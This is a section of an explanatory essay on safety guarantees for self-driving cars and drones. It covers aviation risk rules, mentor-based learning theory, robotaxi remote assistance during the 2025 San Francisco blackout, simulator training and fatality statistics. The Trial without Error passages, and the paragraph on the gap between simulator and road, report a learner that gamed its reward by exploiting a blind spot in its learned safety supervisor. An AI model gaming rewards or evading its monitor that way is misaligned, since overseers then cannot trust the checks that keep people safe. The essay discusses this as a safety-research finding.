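
### How European rules set the acceptable risk

A planned crash needs empty ground, which the operator has to arrange before take-off. In the European Union, operators of medium-risk drone flights can do this with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, includes the current version, 2.5, in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

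SORA divides the surroundings into an operational volume, a ground risk buffer around it, and an adjacent area beyond the buffer. The operational volume consists of the planned flight area and a contingency volume, which gives the drone room to deal with problems. In the example above, a 100 m buffer would be enough for a drone that cuts its motors at the edge of the operational volume, but not for one that drifts 200 m under a parachute.

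The method's target is fewer than one death per million flight hours among people on the ground who are not involved in the operation. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots are mainly responsible for keeping their aircraft apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control is responsible.

These targets determine how often an operator may lose control. If one loss of control in 100 killed someone on the ground, the operator could have at most one per 10,000 flight hours. A better fallback, such as a parachute that cut the risk to one death per 1,000 losses of control, would let a less reliable drone meet the same target, with up to one loss of control per 1,000 hours.

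Under SORA, the operator rates the ground risk from the drone's size and speed and the population density below, and the air risk from the type of airspace. The two ratings give a level from I to VI, and higher levels require stronger evidence for 17 safety objectives. SORA sets a separate containment requirement of low, medium or high, which depends partly on how many people live in the adjacent area and whether an outdoor crowd will gather within 1 km. A flight over empty fields may therefore need strong containment if a festival is taking place nearby.

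EASA (2025) adopted version 2.5 in September 2025 and kept version 2.0 in force alongside it. According to EASA, the new version relaxes some containment requirements.

SORA's target is a rate, so the number of deaths it allows grows with flight hours. A group of drones that flies 10 million hours a year could kill nine people in that time and still meet the target. The method also leaves out collisions between two drones and damage to critical infrastructure. A lost-link routine that lands a drone on a power station could therefore pass the assessment, though EASA says the risk of such damage should be assessed separately.

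### The US rules

The United States is close to a general rule, known as Part 108, for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. The final version was due in December 2026 and was still under federal review on 3 December, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

The proposal would let operators choose their own lost-link manoeuvre but limit where it could go wrong. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, operators would need approval for the area where they fly, adequate radio coverage there and procedures for lost communications. Drones would stay at or below 400 feet and automatically detect and avoid other cooperating aircraft. They could fly over people, under restrictions that tighten with population density, but not over concerts, sporting events or crowded parks.

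Operators would also have to report unplanned or precautionary landings, losses of control or communication, and malfunctions that take a drone into unauthorized areas. They would report each drone's total flight hours and any operation that causes more than $500 of property damage. The FAA could then calculate how many unplanned landings drones make per flight hour and how often those landings damage property. The official data on robotaxis do not yet allow the same calculation.

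## Asking a person for help when the vehicle cannot wait

The abstention guarantee requires a safe default, but a second family of guarantees relies on the learner asking a mentor for help instead. A student driver, for example, has an instructor in the next seat who can point out a fatal mistake before the student makes it.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

In their first paper on mentors, Plaut and colleagues define the payoff in each round, μ, as the chance of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving the whole run is then a product:

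μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's. Small risks add up quickly in such a product. A car with a 99.999% chance of safely completing each trip has only a 37% chance of safely completing 100,000 trips.

The learner never observes these payoffs. A driver who survives a risky overtaking manoeuvre does not find out whether the chance of a crash was one in ten or one in a million. The learner gets information only from the mentor, who shows which action they would take in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues want both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to tend to zero as runs get longer. Regret is measured relative to the mentor, so a learner with a reckless mentor can satisfy the theorem and still crash.

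To use an answer more than once, the learner has to carry it over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that allows this local generalization. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

| μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′)) | ≤ L‖x − x′‖

If the mentor brakes when the gap to the next car is 40 m, braking at 41 m is almost as safe as whatever the mentor would do at that distance. The learner doesn't need to know L, but it must be able to measure how far apart two situations are.

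### Why a few questions may not be enough

Local generalization alone does not guarantee safety. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor a question tends to zero, the worst-case regret tends to 1. In the worst case, the learner is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would.

The construction divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the learner can't use an answer from one section to work out which action is safe in another. Suppose there are a million rounds and 10,000 sections, L = 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of catastrophe, and 1 in 40,000 on average.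 But the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of surviving them all is about 1 in 77,000.

### When the mentor is predictable enough

The construction works because the mentor's behaviour follows no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. They use two standard measures of complexity:

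- **VC dimension** is the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers. For rules of the form "brake if the gap is below some threshold", it is 1, because no such rule brakes at 50 m but not at 40 m. If the VC dimension is finite, the theorem also needs inputs that do not concentrate too heavily on a few situations.
- **Littlestone dimension** is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner by choosing the order of the situations. If it is finite, the theorem holds for any sequence of inputs.

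The algorithm works as follows.

1. Give every candidate policy a weight. Pick one at random in proportion to the weights, and see which action it recommends.
2. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor chose that action. If even that one is too different, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store it.
3. Otherwise, take the recommended action.
4. In a small random share of rounds, ask anyway, and lower the weights of policies that disagree with the answer.

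The weights limit how often the learner departs from what the mentor would do, and the similarity check limits how much risk each departure adds. With one input dimension, L = 1 and a million rounds, the learner takes about 100 wrong actions, ignoring constants and logarithms. Each adds a risk of at most about 1 in 10,000, so together they add at most about 1%.

### Environments with traps

This first result covers only the chance of catastrophe. A car that never leaves its garage avoids crashes but is useless. So in their follow-up paper, Plaut and colleagues also give the learner ordinary rewards, in an environment that can contain traps.

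They proved that if the total added risk of catastrophe is at most R, the learner's reward over T rounds falls short of the mentor's by at most (T + 1)R. Roughly, an error can lead the learner into a state the mentor would have avoided, and the learner can then lose at most 1 unit of reward in each remaining round. Their algorithm keeps R to about T^(−1/(2n+2)), where n is the number of input dimensions, so the lost reward is about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). This grows more slowly than T, even without resets or a known safe action. The number of questions to the mentor grows at the same rate as the lost reward.

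The table applies both theorems to a million rounds, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Input dimensions | First theorem: added risk | First theorem: questions | Second theorem: lost reward | Second theorem: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 | 530,000 | 530,000 |

Even the one-dimensional case is demanding for a vehicle. If each round is a control step of a hundredth of a second, 100,000 questions in a million rounds means ten questions a second. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

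### The answer arrives before the car has to act

Both theorems also assume that help is instant. In every round the learner sees the situation, decides whether to ask, gets the answer and then acts. The situation does not change while the mentor is answering. In their comparison of learning models, Plaut and colleagues list the query result as observed "before choosing action".

A car at 30 m/s covers 150 m while it waits 5 seconds for a person to answer. Suppose it detects an unfamiliar object 150 m ahead and asks whether it can drive over the object. The car needs 90 m to stop, so it can wait only 2 seconds before braking. To wait the full 5 seconds, it would have to detect the object from 240 m away.

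The mentor's answer may also be out of date when it arrives. A mentor who says "change lanes" is responding to the traffic of five seconds earlier. Under local generalization, the possible error grows with the distance between the old situation and the new one, and in fast traffic the two can differ a lot.

While it waits for the mentor's help, the learner has to rely on the inaction or fallback policy that Plaut recommends. For a moving vehicle, the guarantee based on asking for help therefore still requires a safe default to exist, which is the assumption the mentor was supposed to replace.

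A mentor does weaken the assumption, because the default has to be safe only until the answer comes. A drone that can hover for 20 minutes can easily wait 5 seconds. But this works only if somebody guarantees a maximum reply time. Otherwise, the vehicle has to be prepared to get no answer at all.

### Handing control back to the driver

A driver in the car seems to be the quickest mentor available. In *Online Learning with Abstention* (2018), Cortes, De Salvo and colleagues give the example of a driving assistant that must decide at each instant whether to keep steering or return control to the driver. In their model, abstaining has a known price c between 0 and 1, and a wrong prediction also costs at most 1. With K candidate rules for when to steer and when to hand over, one of their algorithms has regret of at most

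√( 2(c² + 1) · T · ln K )

With ten rules and a penalty of 0.1, this is about 2,200 over a million rounds. The model limits every loss to 1, so a fatal crash can count no more than any other wrong prediction.

Cortes and colleagues also found that abstaining can keep a learner from discovering its mistakes. Suppose one rule hands control to a person whenever the road is wet, while another keeps steering and does well on wet roads. If the first rule looks slightly better on dry roads, a simple learner may choose it everywhere. The learner then hands over control each time it rains and never finds out that the second rule would have steered well. Cortes and colleagues designed an algorithm that avoids this bias.

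The penalty for asking the driver for help has to account for everything that happens during the handover, including the time the driver needs to look up, understand the scene and take the wheel. Under UN Regulation No. 157, if the driver does not respond, the system normally has to keep driving for at least 10 seconds after asking them to take over.

### A supervisor who watches all the time

A supervisor who is already watching can respond much faster than a driver who has to be called back. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested constant supervision on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked any catastrophic action before it took effect. The researchers then trained a second program, the "Blocker", to imitate the person's decisions and take over supervision.

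In Pong and Space Invaders, where the forbidden actions were simple, the learner caused no catastrophes. In Road Runner, losing a life on the first level counted as a catastrophe, and supervision cut the rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001. An earlier version of the Blocker failed after 16 million frames. The learner could score more by dying and repeating the level, and it came to exploit a corner of the screen where the Blocker did not detect the danger.

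Saunders and colleagues used only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a change of course can prevent at the last moment. They note that only some driving catastrophes are of this kind, and that their method excludes inherently fast tasks. In Pong, the supervisor took 0.8 seconds on average to judge each frame. A car heading for a wall at 30 m/s has to start braking 75 m away, so a supervisor who took as long would have to start judging the danger 99 m away, when nothing has visibly gone wrong.

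The method also needs more human time when the learner attempts catastrophic actions less often, because the Blocker is trained on examples of them. In Pong, the learner attempted one about every 166 frames, and collecting the 120 examples needed to train the Blocker took about four hours. If the learner had attempted one only every 100,000 frames, which is still far more often than cars attempt fatal manoeuvres, collecting the examples would have taken 110 days.

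### When waiting is itself a risk

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) lets the learner occasionally delegate an action to an adviser. The method works without resets and in environments with traps, but it requires finite numbers of states, actions and hypotheses about the environment. The adviser must take only safe actions and have some chance of picking the best one. Under these assumptions, the learner can eventually outperform the adviser, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their learner will match the mentor.

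Another version of delegative learning covers "dangerous" states, in which disaster may occur at any step until the learner reaches safety. Under suitable conditions, the learner escapes with probability close to 1, even where the adviser alone would almost certainly fail.

A car stopped in a live lane is in a state like this. If the chance of a rear-end crash is 1 in 10,000 per second, waiting 10 seconds for advice adds a risk of 0.1%, while waiting 10 minutes adds almost 6%. The model includes the time the learner spends in danger, but a delegated action still takes effect in the same step, so this guarantee does not cover a slow reply either.

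### What remote helpers may do

Robotaxi companies use human helpers every day. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote assistance works. The table summarises the arrangements five of them described.

| Company | What the helper may do | How the vehicle stays safe without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Give information or suggest a path | Keeps control and makes its own decisions |
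| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | Typically stops or slows to a crawl before asking |
| Aurora (trucks) | Give information or advice | Carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | Goes to a safe state if the connection fails |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Drives without remote help in normal operation |

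None of the five relies on a helper to prevent an imminent crash. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a missing reply should not affect the truck's safety. Waymo says in its letter to Markey that it does not design its requests to help with real-time collision avoidance. The mentor in the theory tells the learner which action is safe, but in practice the vehicle has to find a safe action by itself, and the helper mostly gets it moving again or resolves an ambiguity.

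The helper's reaction time adds more delay than the connection does. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, gives average one-way connection delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and a longest reported delay of 500 milliseconds. A car at 30 m/s covers 15 m in 500 milliseconds. Waymo describes its average time from request to advice as "a matter of seconds", and a car at the same speed covers 90 m in 3 seconds. Waymo also says that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an answer arrives.

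Remote helpers can also be wrong. Senator Markey's report cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a helper. The companies told Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case the car's own check did not catch the mistake.

### Questions that come all at once

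One helper can serve many cars if the cars rarely need help at the same time. The average number of busy helpers is

number of cars × requests per car per minute × minutes per request

If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes a minute, about 17 helpers are busy on average. When the requests are independent, the number is usually close to that average, so a company with 30 helpers would nearly always have one free. If something makes every car ask once every five minutes, the company needs 200 helpers.

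Suppose the company has only 20 helpers, and each car stops until it gets an answer. The helpers can deal with 20 cars a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets its turn once every 50 minutes. In that time it spends one minute with a helper, drives for four, and waits for the other 45. At any moment, about 900 cars are waiting.

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). This gives each car an average of 84 seconds of help per hour. That may be plenty on a normal day, but outsiders cannot check because every company refused to tell Markey how often its cars need help.

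### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. According to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a report by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

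The cars' rule was to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But they sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. The power cut caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the backlog delayed replies. If Waymo had 70 helpers on duty that day, all 70 would have needed more than 20 minutes to spend one minute on each of the 1,500 stalled cars, even without new requests.

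Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault. Self-driving cars generally stop and ask for help when they are unsure, so the company needed enough people to answer. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, thinks the episode shows a need to regulate how companies use remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

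Stopping and waiting is usually close to harmless for a single car on a slow city street. The harm came from so many cars doing it at once. The harm from abstaining therefore depends on how many other vehicles are abstaining, which a model of a single learner leaves out. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case.

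The power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). A disaster can therefore leave more vehicles needing help while cutting them off from the people who provide it. A drone that loses its link similarly loses its operator, perhaps when it needs one most.

More helpers would shorten such a queue, but many of the cars were asking nearly the same question. In Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, a stored answer makes the next dark signal more familiar, so the learner asks less often. A fleet could share such answers among all its cars. Waymo took a related approach after the power cut by sending its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution during its early deployment. Fewer checks mean less waiting,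 but the cars then make more decisions without human help at junctions where the lights have failed.

At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption and said it had introduced a system for prioritising problems. According to SFCTA, Waymo's representatives would not say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

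## Where cars and drones do their learning

A crash in a simulator wastes only computing time, and engineers can restart the scene as often as they like. In learning theory terms, the environment has no traps because it resets. A company can therefore let its driving software learn by trial and error in a simulator, then use the finished policy on the road.

### How Waymo trains and releases its software

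Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two loops. In the inner loop, the driving model practises in a simulator by reinforcement learning, which means that it receives rewards and penalties for what it does. A second model, called the Critic, helps to score it. The outer loop starts from recordings of real driverless trips:

1. The Critic picks out moments when the car could have driven better.
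2. Waymo generates better behaviour for those moments and trains the driving model on it.
3. The new version drives in the simulator, and the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
4. Waymo releases the version to its cars only after a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

Waymo reviews its system against twelve acceptance criteria before it releases a safety-relevant software update, enters a new area or introduces a new type of vehicle, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025). In a new city, it starts with human drivers. In Denver, employees first sat behind the wheel, and then the cars drove empty before the service opened to passengers, according to Westword's *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*.

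In this process, a car explores only in the simulator and never tries an action on a public road just to find out what happens. On the road, a separate layer of software checks each planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, much like the safety filters that researchers use for exploration. Other robotaxi companies and drone operators may work differently. In research on drones, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues also kept trial and error in simulation.

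Regulators have leaned towards the same separation. By early 2021, the UN's working group on automated vehicles had heard that continuous learning in an individual car, as opposed to a whole fleet, was an open regulatory issue, according to session notes on GlobalAutoRegs. In 2022, a car industry representative supported the group's view that a new version of AI software needs approval if it affects a vehicle's certification (GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence*). A car that rewrote its driving policy after every trip would fit badly with such a rule. An expert reviewing *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), a paper by the motor industry associations CLEPA and OICA, praised its sequence of developing, testing, freezing and then deploying software.

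Even when the software is frozen, some lessons still come from the road, where a mistake is permanent. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that driving without a human reveals situations that simulations and test drivers hide. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that in physical AI "there is no click reboot or reload or refresh."

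### Bandits that can explore without consequences

Two older forum analyses, which develop an idea of Jessica Taylor's, show what a learner gains from harmless exploration. In the simpler one, the learner has an exploration phase in which it may pick any policy, however dangerous, because the consequences are simulated or because people merely judge them. It then has to choose one policy to deploy. A policy's score in a given situation is

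M = R − C/τ

Here R is the ordinary reward, C is the probability of a catastrophe, and τ is the risk tolerance. If τ is one in a million and a catastrophe is certain, the penalty is a million units of reward.

Standard methods are very slow when scores have such a huge range, because the number of trials they need grows with the square of the range, which is 10^12 in this case. The underlying problem is that a learner that samples ordinary traffic hardly ever encounters a catastrophe.

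The analysis makes two changes:

- **The learner practises on suspicious situations.** The designers guess where catastrophes are likely, and the learner samples from that guess. If a scene comes up 1,000 times as often in practice as on real roads, its penalty counts for a thousandth.
- **The penalty has a cap.** The cap is a(b + ε), where b is the largest possible reward, ε is the shortfall in score that the designers will accept, and a measures how wrong the guess may be. With a = 10, no situation may be more than ten times as common among real catastrophes as the designers guessed.

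With b = 1, a = 10 and a small ε, the squared range falls from 10^12 to about 120. The cap still rules out dangerous policies. If a policy's true risk were high enough for the cap to understate it, the average capped penalty would still be at least b + ε, which is more than the policy could earn. A policy with no risk would then score at least ε higher. So any policy within ε of the best capped score is also within ε of the best true score, and its probability of catastrophe is below τ(b + ε), or about one in a million.

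The result depends on the designers' guess about which catastrophes are possible. If they rule out a kind that can happen, no finite a will work. This is one reason to simulate strange situations. Waymo's simulator can generate a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac, a lorry facing the wrong way or an elephant in the road (Waymo, 2026). The proof also assumes that the learner has accurate figures for how common each situation is, and nobody has good figures for some of these, such as an elephant in the road.

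The other analysis has no separate phases. In each round the learner picks a policy, then randomly chooses whether to explore or deploy it. When exploring, it observes the policy's reward and risk but earns nothing, and when deploying, it earns the reward but observes neither. The riskier the policy looks, the more likely the learner is to explore, and above a certain level of risk it always explores.

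Both the regret and the number of exploration rounds are then of order T^(5/6), even if an adversary chooses the situations. Ignoring constants, that is 100,000 exploration rounds in a million. Neither figure depends on τ, so the learner can be extremely averse to catastrophe without exploring more. However, the highest risk it will accept in a deployment round is τ·T^(1/6), which is ten times τ in a run of a million rounds and about 32 times τ in a run of a billion. This limit rises with the length of the run, as it does with Liaw and Plaut's trusted region.

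The learner also needs upper estimates of each policy's risk before it starts, and these can't be too high overall. At least one policy must never carry any risk, which again requires the safe action that a moving car lacks. The coin toss poses another problem for a car. If the car is travelling at 30 m/s when it meets a situation it ought to explore, it can't explore it in a simulator before acting. It has to act immediately, though it can study the situation afterwards.

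### The gap between simulator and road

Cars and drones can explore harmlessly in a simulator, but what they learn there can be dangerous where the simulator differs from the world. Suppose a simulator assumes that a car can brake at 6 m/s², but the real road allows only 5 m/s². If the car brakes from 30 m/s when it is 80 m from a wall, it stops with 5 m to spare in the simulator, however many times the test is repeated. On the road, it hits the wall at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

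Other drivers are harder to simulate than brakes. Waymo found that replaying recorded traffic was not enough, because the recorded cars don't respond to the simulated car. It uses "closed-loop" simulation, in which surrounding traffic reacts to what the simulated car does. Engineers can test whether a car that gave way could safely have driven on. A cautious car that never merges into tight gaps could use such simulations to learn whether drivers behind would have made room, but only if the simulated drivers are as patient as real ones.

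If at most a fraction g of trips under a given policy would turn out differently on the road than in the simulator, the real crash rate is at most the simulated crash rate plus g. To guarantee fewer than one crash in a million trips from simulation alone, g has to be below one in a million.

Waabi, which develops self-driving vehicles, has published a measurement of the gap between its simulator and real driving. It compared how its software drove in paired real and simulated tests, and the simulator scored 99.7% for realism, according to Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026). Other companies do not share similar measurements, though Waymo says its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date.

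The score is high, but it measures how similarly the car drives, not how often the simulator misses a crash. If the remaining 0.3% were a share of trips, the bound above would allow three extra crashes per 1,000 trips. The true number of extra crashes could be far lower, since most differences in driving are harmless. These crashes could also be concentrated in the rare scenes that matter most, where there is little real driving to compare with.

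Training can widen the gap between a simulator and the real world, because a learner that maximizes reward in a simulator will also exploit the simulator's mistakes. The Road Runner player in Saunders and colleagues' experiment similarly exploited a blind spot in its supervisor program. A simulator that is accurate for the policy before training may therefore be less accurate for the policy after training. Connected Automated Driving reports that the UN rules adopted in June 2026 call for validated virtual test environments.

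### The operational design domain as a trusted region

Companies write down many of the limits of even a well-trained policy as its operational design domain. In an undated guideline, the European Commission asks manufacturers to declare at least the road types, geographical area, speed range, weather and any limits on night driving. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) notes that the criteria for acceptable risk in EU law are specific to each system's domain.

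This resembles the trusted region of the abstention bandit. In both cases, the designers draw a boundary before the machine starts, and the machine may use its task policy only inside it.

Both can also grow with evidence. Tesla recently extended its robotaxi hours in Austin from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). Elon Musk said the company was holding back from later hours mainly to avoid running over pets that are hard to see in the dark. Liaw and Plaut's published algorithm does not enlarge its region this way, but they suggest doing so as an improvement.

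However, the trusted region contains inputs close to familiar ones, while a domain is a list of conditions that somebody can check. A car can satisfy every condition on the list and still meet something unfamiliar. For example, Waymo's cars were still on San Francisco's streets when the city's traffic lights went dark in December 2025.

The comparison fails most seriously when a car leaves its domain mid-trip. The delivery drone makes its choice before take-off, but a car may set off in clear weather and run into fog an hour later, when it can no longer abstain without risk. A car can also leave its domain because the traffic around it changes. BMW's first Level 3 system drives only in motorway traffic jams, at up to 60 km/h (*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025)), so the driver has to take over when the jam clears.

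Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s detects a fog bank 200 m ahead, and fog is outside its operating domain. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car needs about 412 m to stop under the normal sequence in UN Regulation No. 157. It enters the fog in less than 7 seconds, before it has begun to brake. To stop in time, it would have to detect the fog from more than twice as far away.

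A domain for a moving vehicle therefore needs a margin. The car should start its fallback early enough to finish it inside the domain, just as a safety filter brakes before the car reaches the edge of its safe set. The margin depends on how quickly conditions can change, so the designers need to forecast weather and traffic as well as describe what the car can handle.

### How many miles without a death are enough?

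Evidence for widening a domain has to come from somewhere, and for fatal crashes it comes slowly. If a fleet has an average of λ fatal events per mile, and the events are independent, its chance of having none in N miles is e^(−λN). This falls to 5% when λN = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. A fleet that has driven N miles without an event can therefore rule out any rate above about

3/N

with 95% confidence.

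The US had 1.02 road deaths per 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives 1.10 for the whole of 2025. A fleet would need the following mileage without a death to support each claim:

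| Claim, with 95% confidence | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| No worse than the 2025 rate | 273 million |
| No worse than the rate in early 2026 | 294 million |
| Ten times safer than the rate in early 2026 | 2.9 billion |

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to its safety data. If there were no deaths over those miles, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.11 per 100 million miles, slightly too high to support the first claim. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported earlier, the fleet would have passed 294 million in about six weeks, but the third claim would take more than a decade. Nobody can total the industry's miles, because US companies have to report crashes but not mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out.

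Waymo's driverless cars have been involved in three fatal crashes, though none appears to have been their fault. In two, a human driver hit the Waymo from behind. In the third, in Dallas in August 2026, a human driver reportedly hit a pedestrian, whose body was thrown against the side of a Waymo.

If we count the two fatal crashes before the end of June, regardless of blame, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3. The upper limit is then 2.3 per 100 million miles, more than twice the national death rate. That comparison is unfair to Waymo, because measuring involvement counts a two-vehicle crash against both vehicles, while the national rate counts each death once. Counting only deaths that the car caused favors Waymo, because the national rate includes some deaths for which no driver was to blame.

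At the national rate, about 2.8 deaths would occur over 271.3 million miles, which is too few to settle the matter either way. Waymo says it has not driven enough to test fatalities separately. Serious injuries are more common, so they can be compared sooner. Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths is 95% below its human benchmark.

The roads differ too, because the national rate covers rural highways and winter storms, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets in places with little or no snow. Its cars will encounter snow in Denver. Until they have driven through enough of it, Waymo has to justify letting them do so with simulation, closed courses and supervised tests.

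Another difficulty is that the 271.3 million miles combine many software releases. Suppose one release drives 4 million miles a week for six weeks without a death. Those 24 million miles alone rule out only death rates above 12.5 per 100 million miles, about twelve times the national rate. To claim a lower rate, the company has to argue that the new release is at least as safe as its predecessors, and it relies largely on the simulator to do so.
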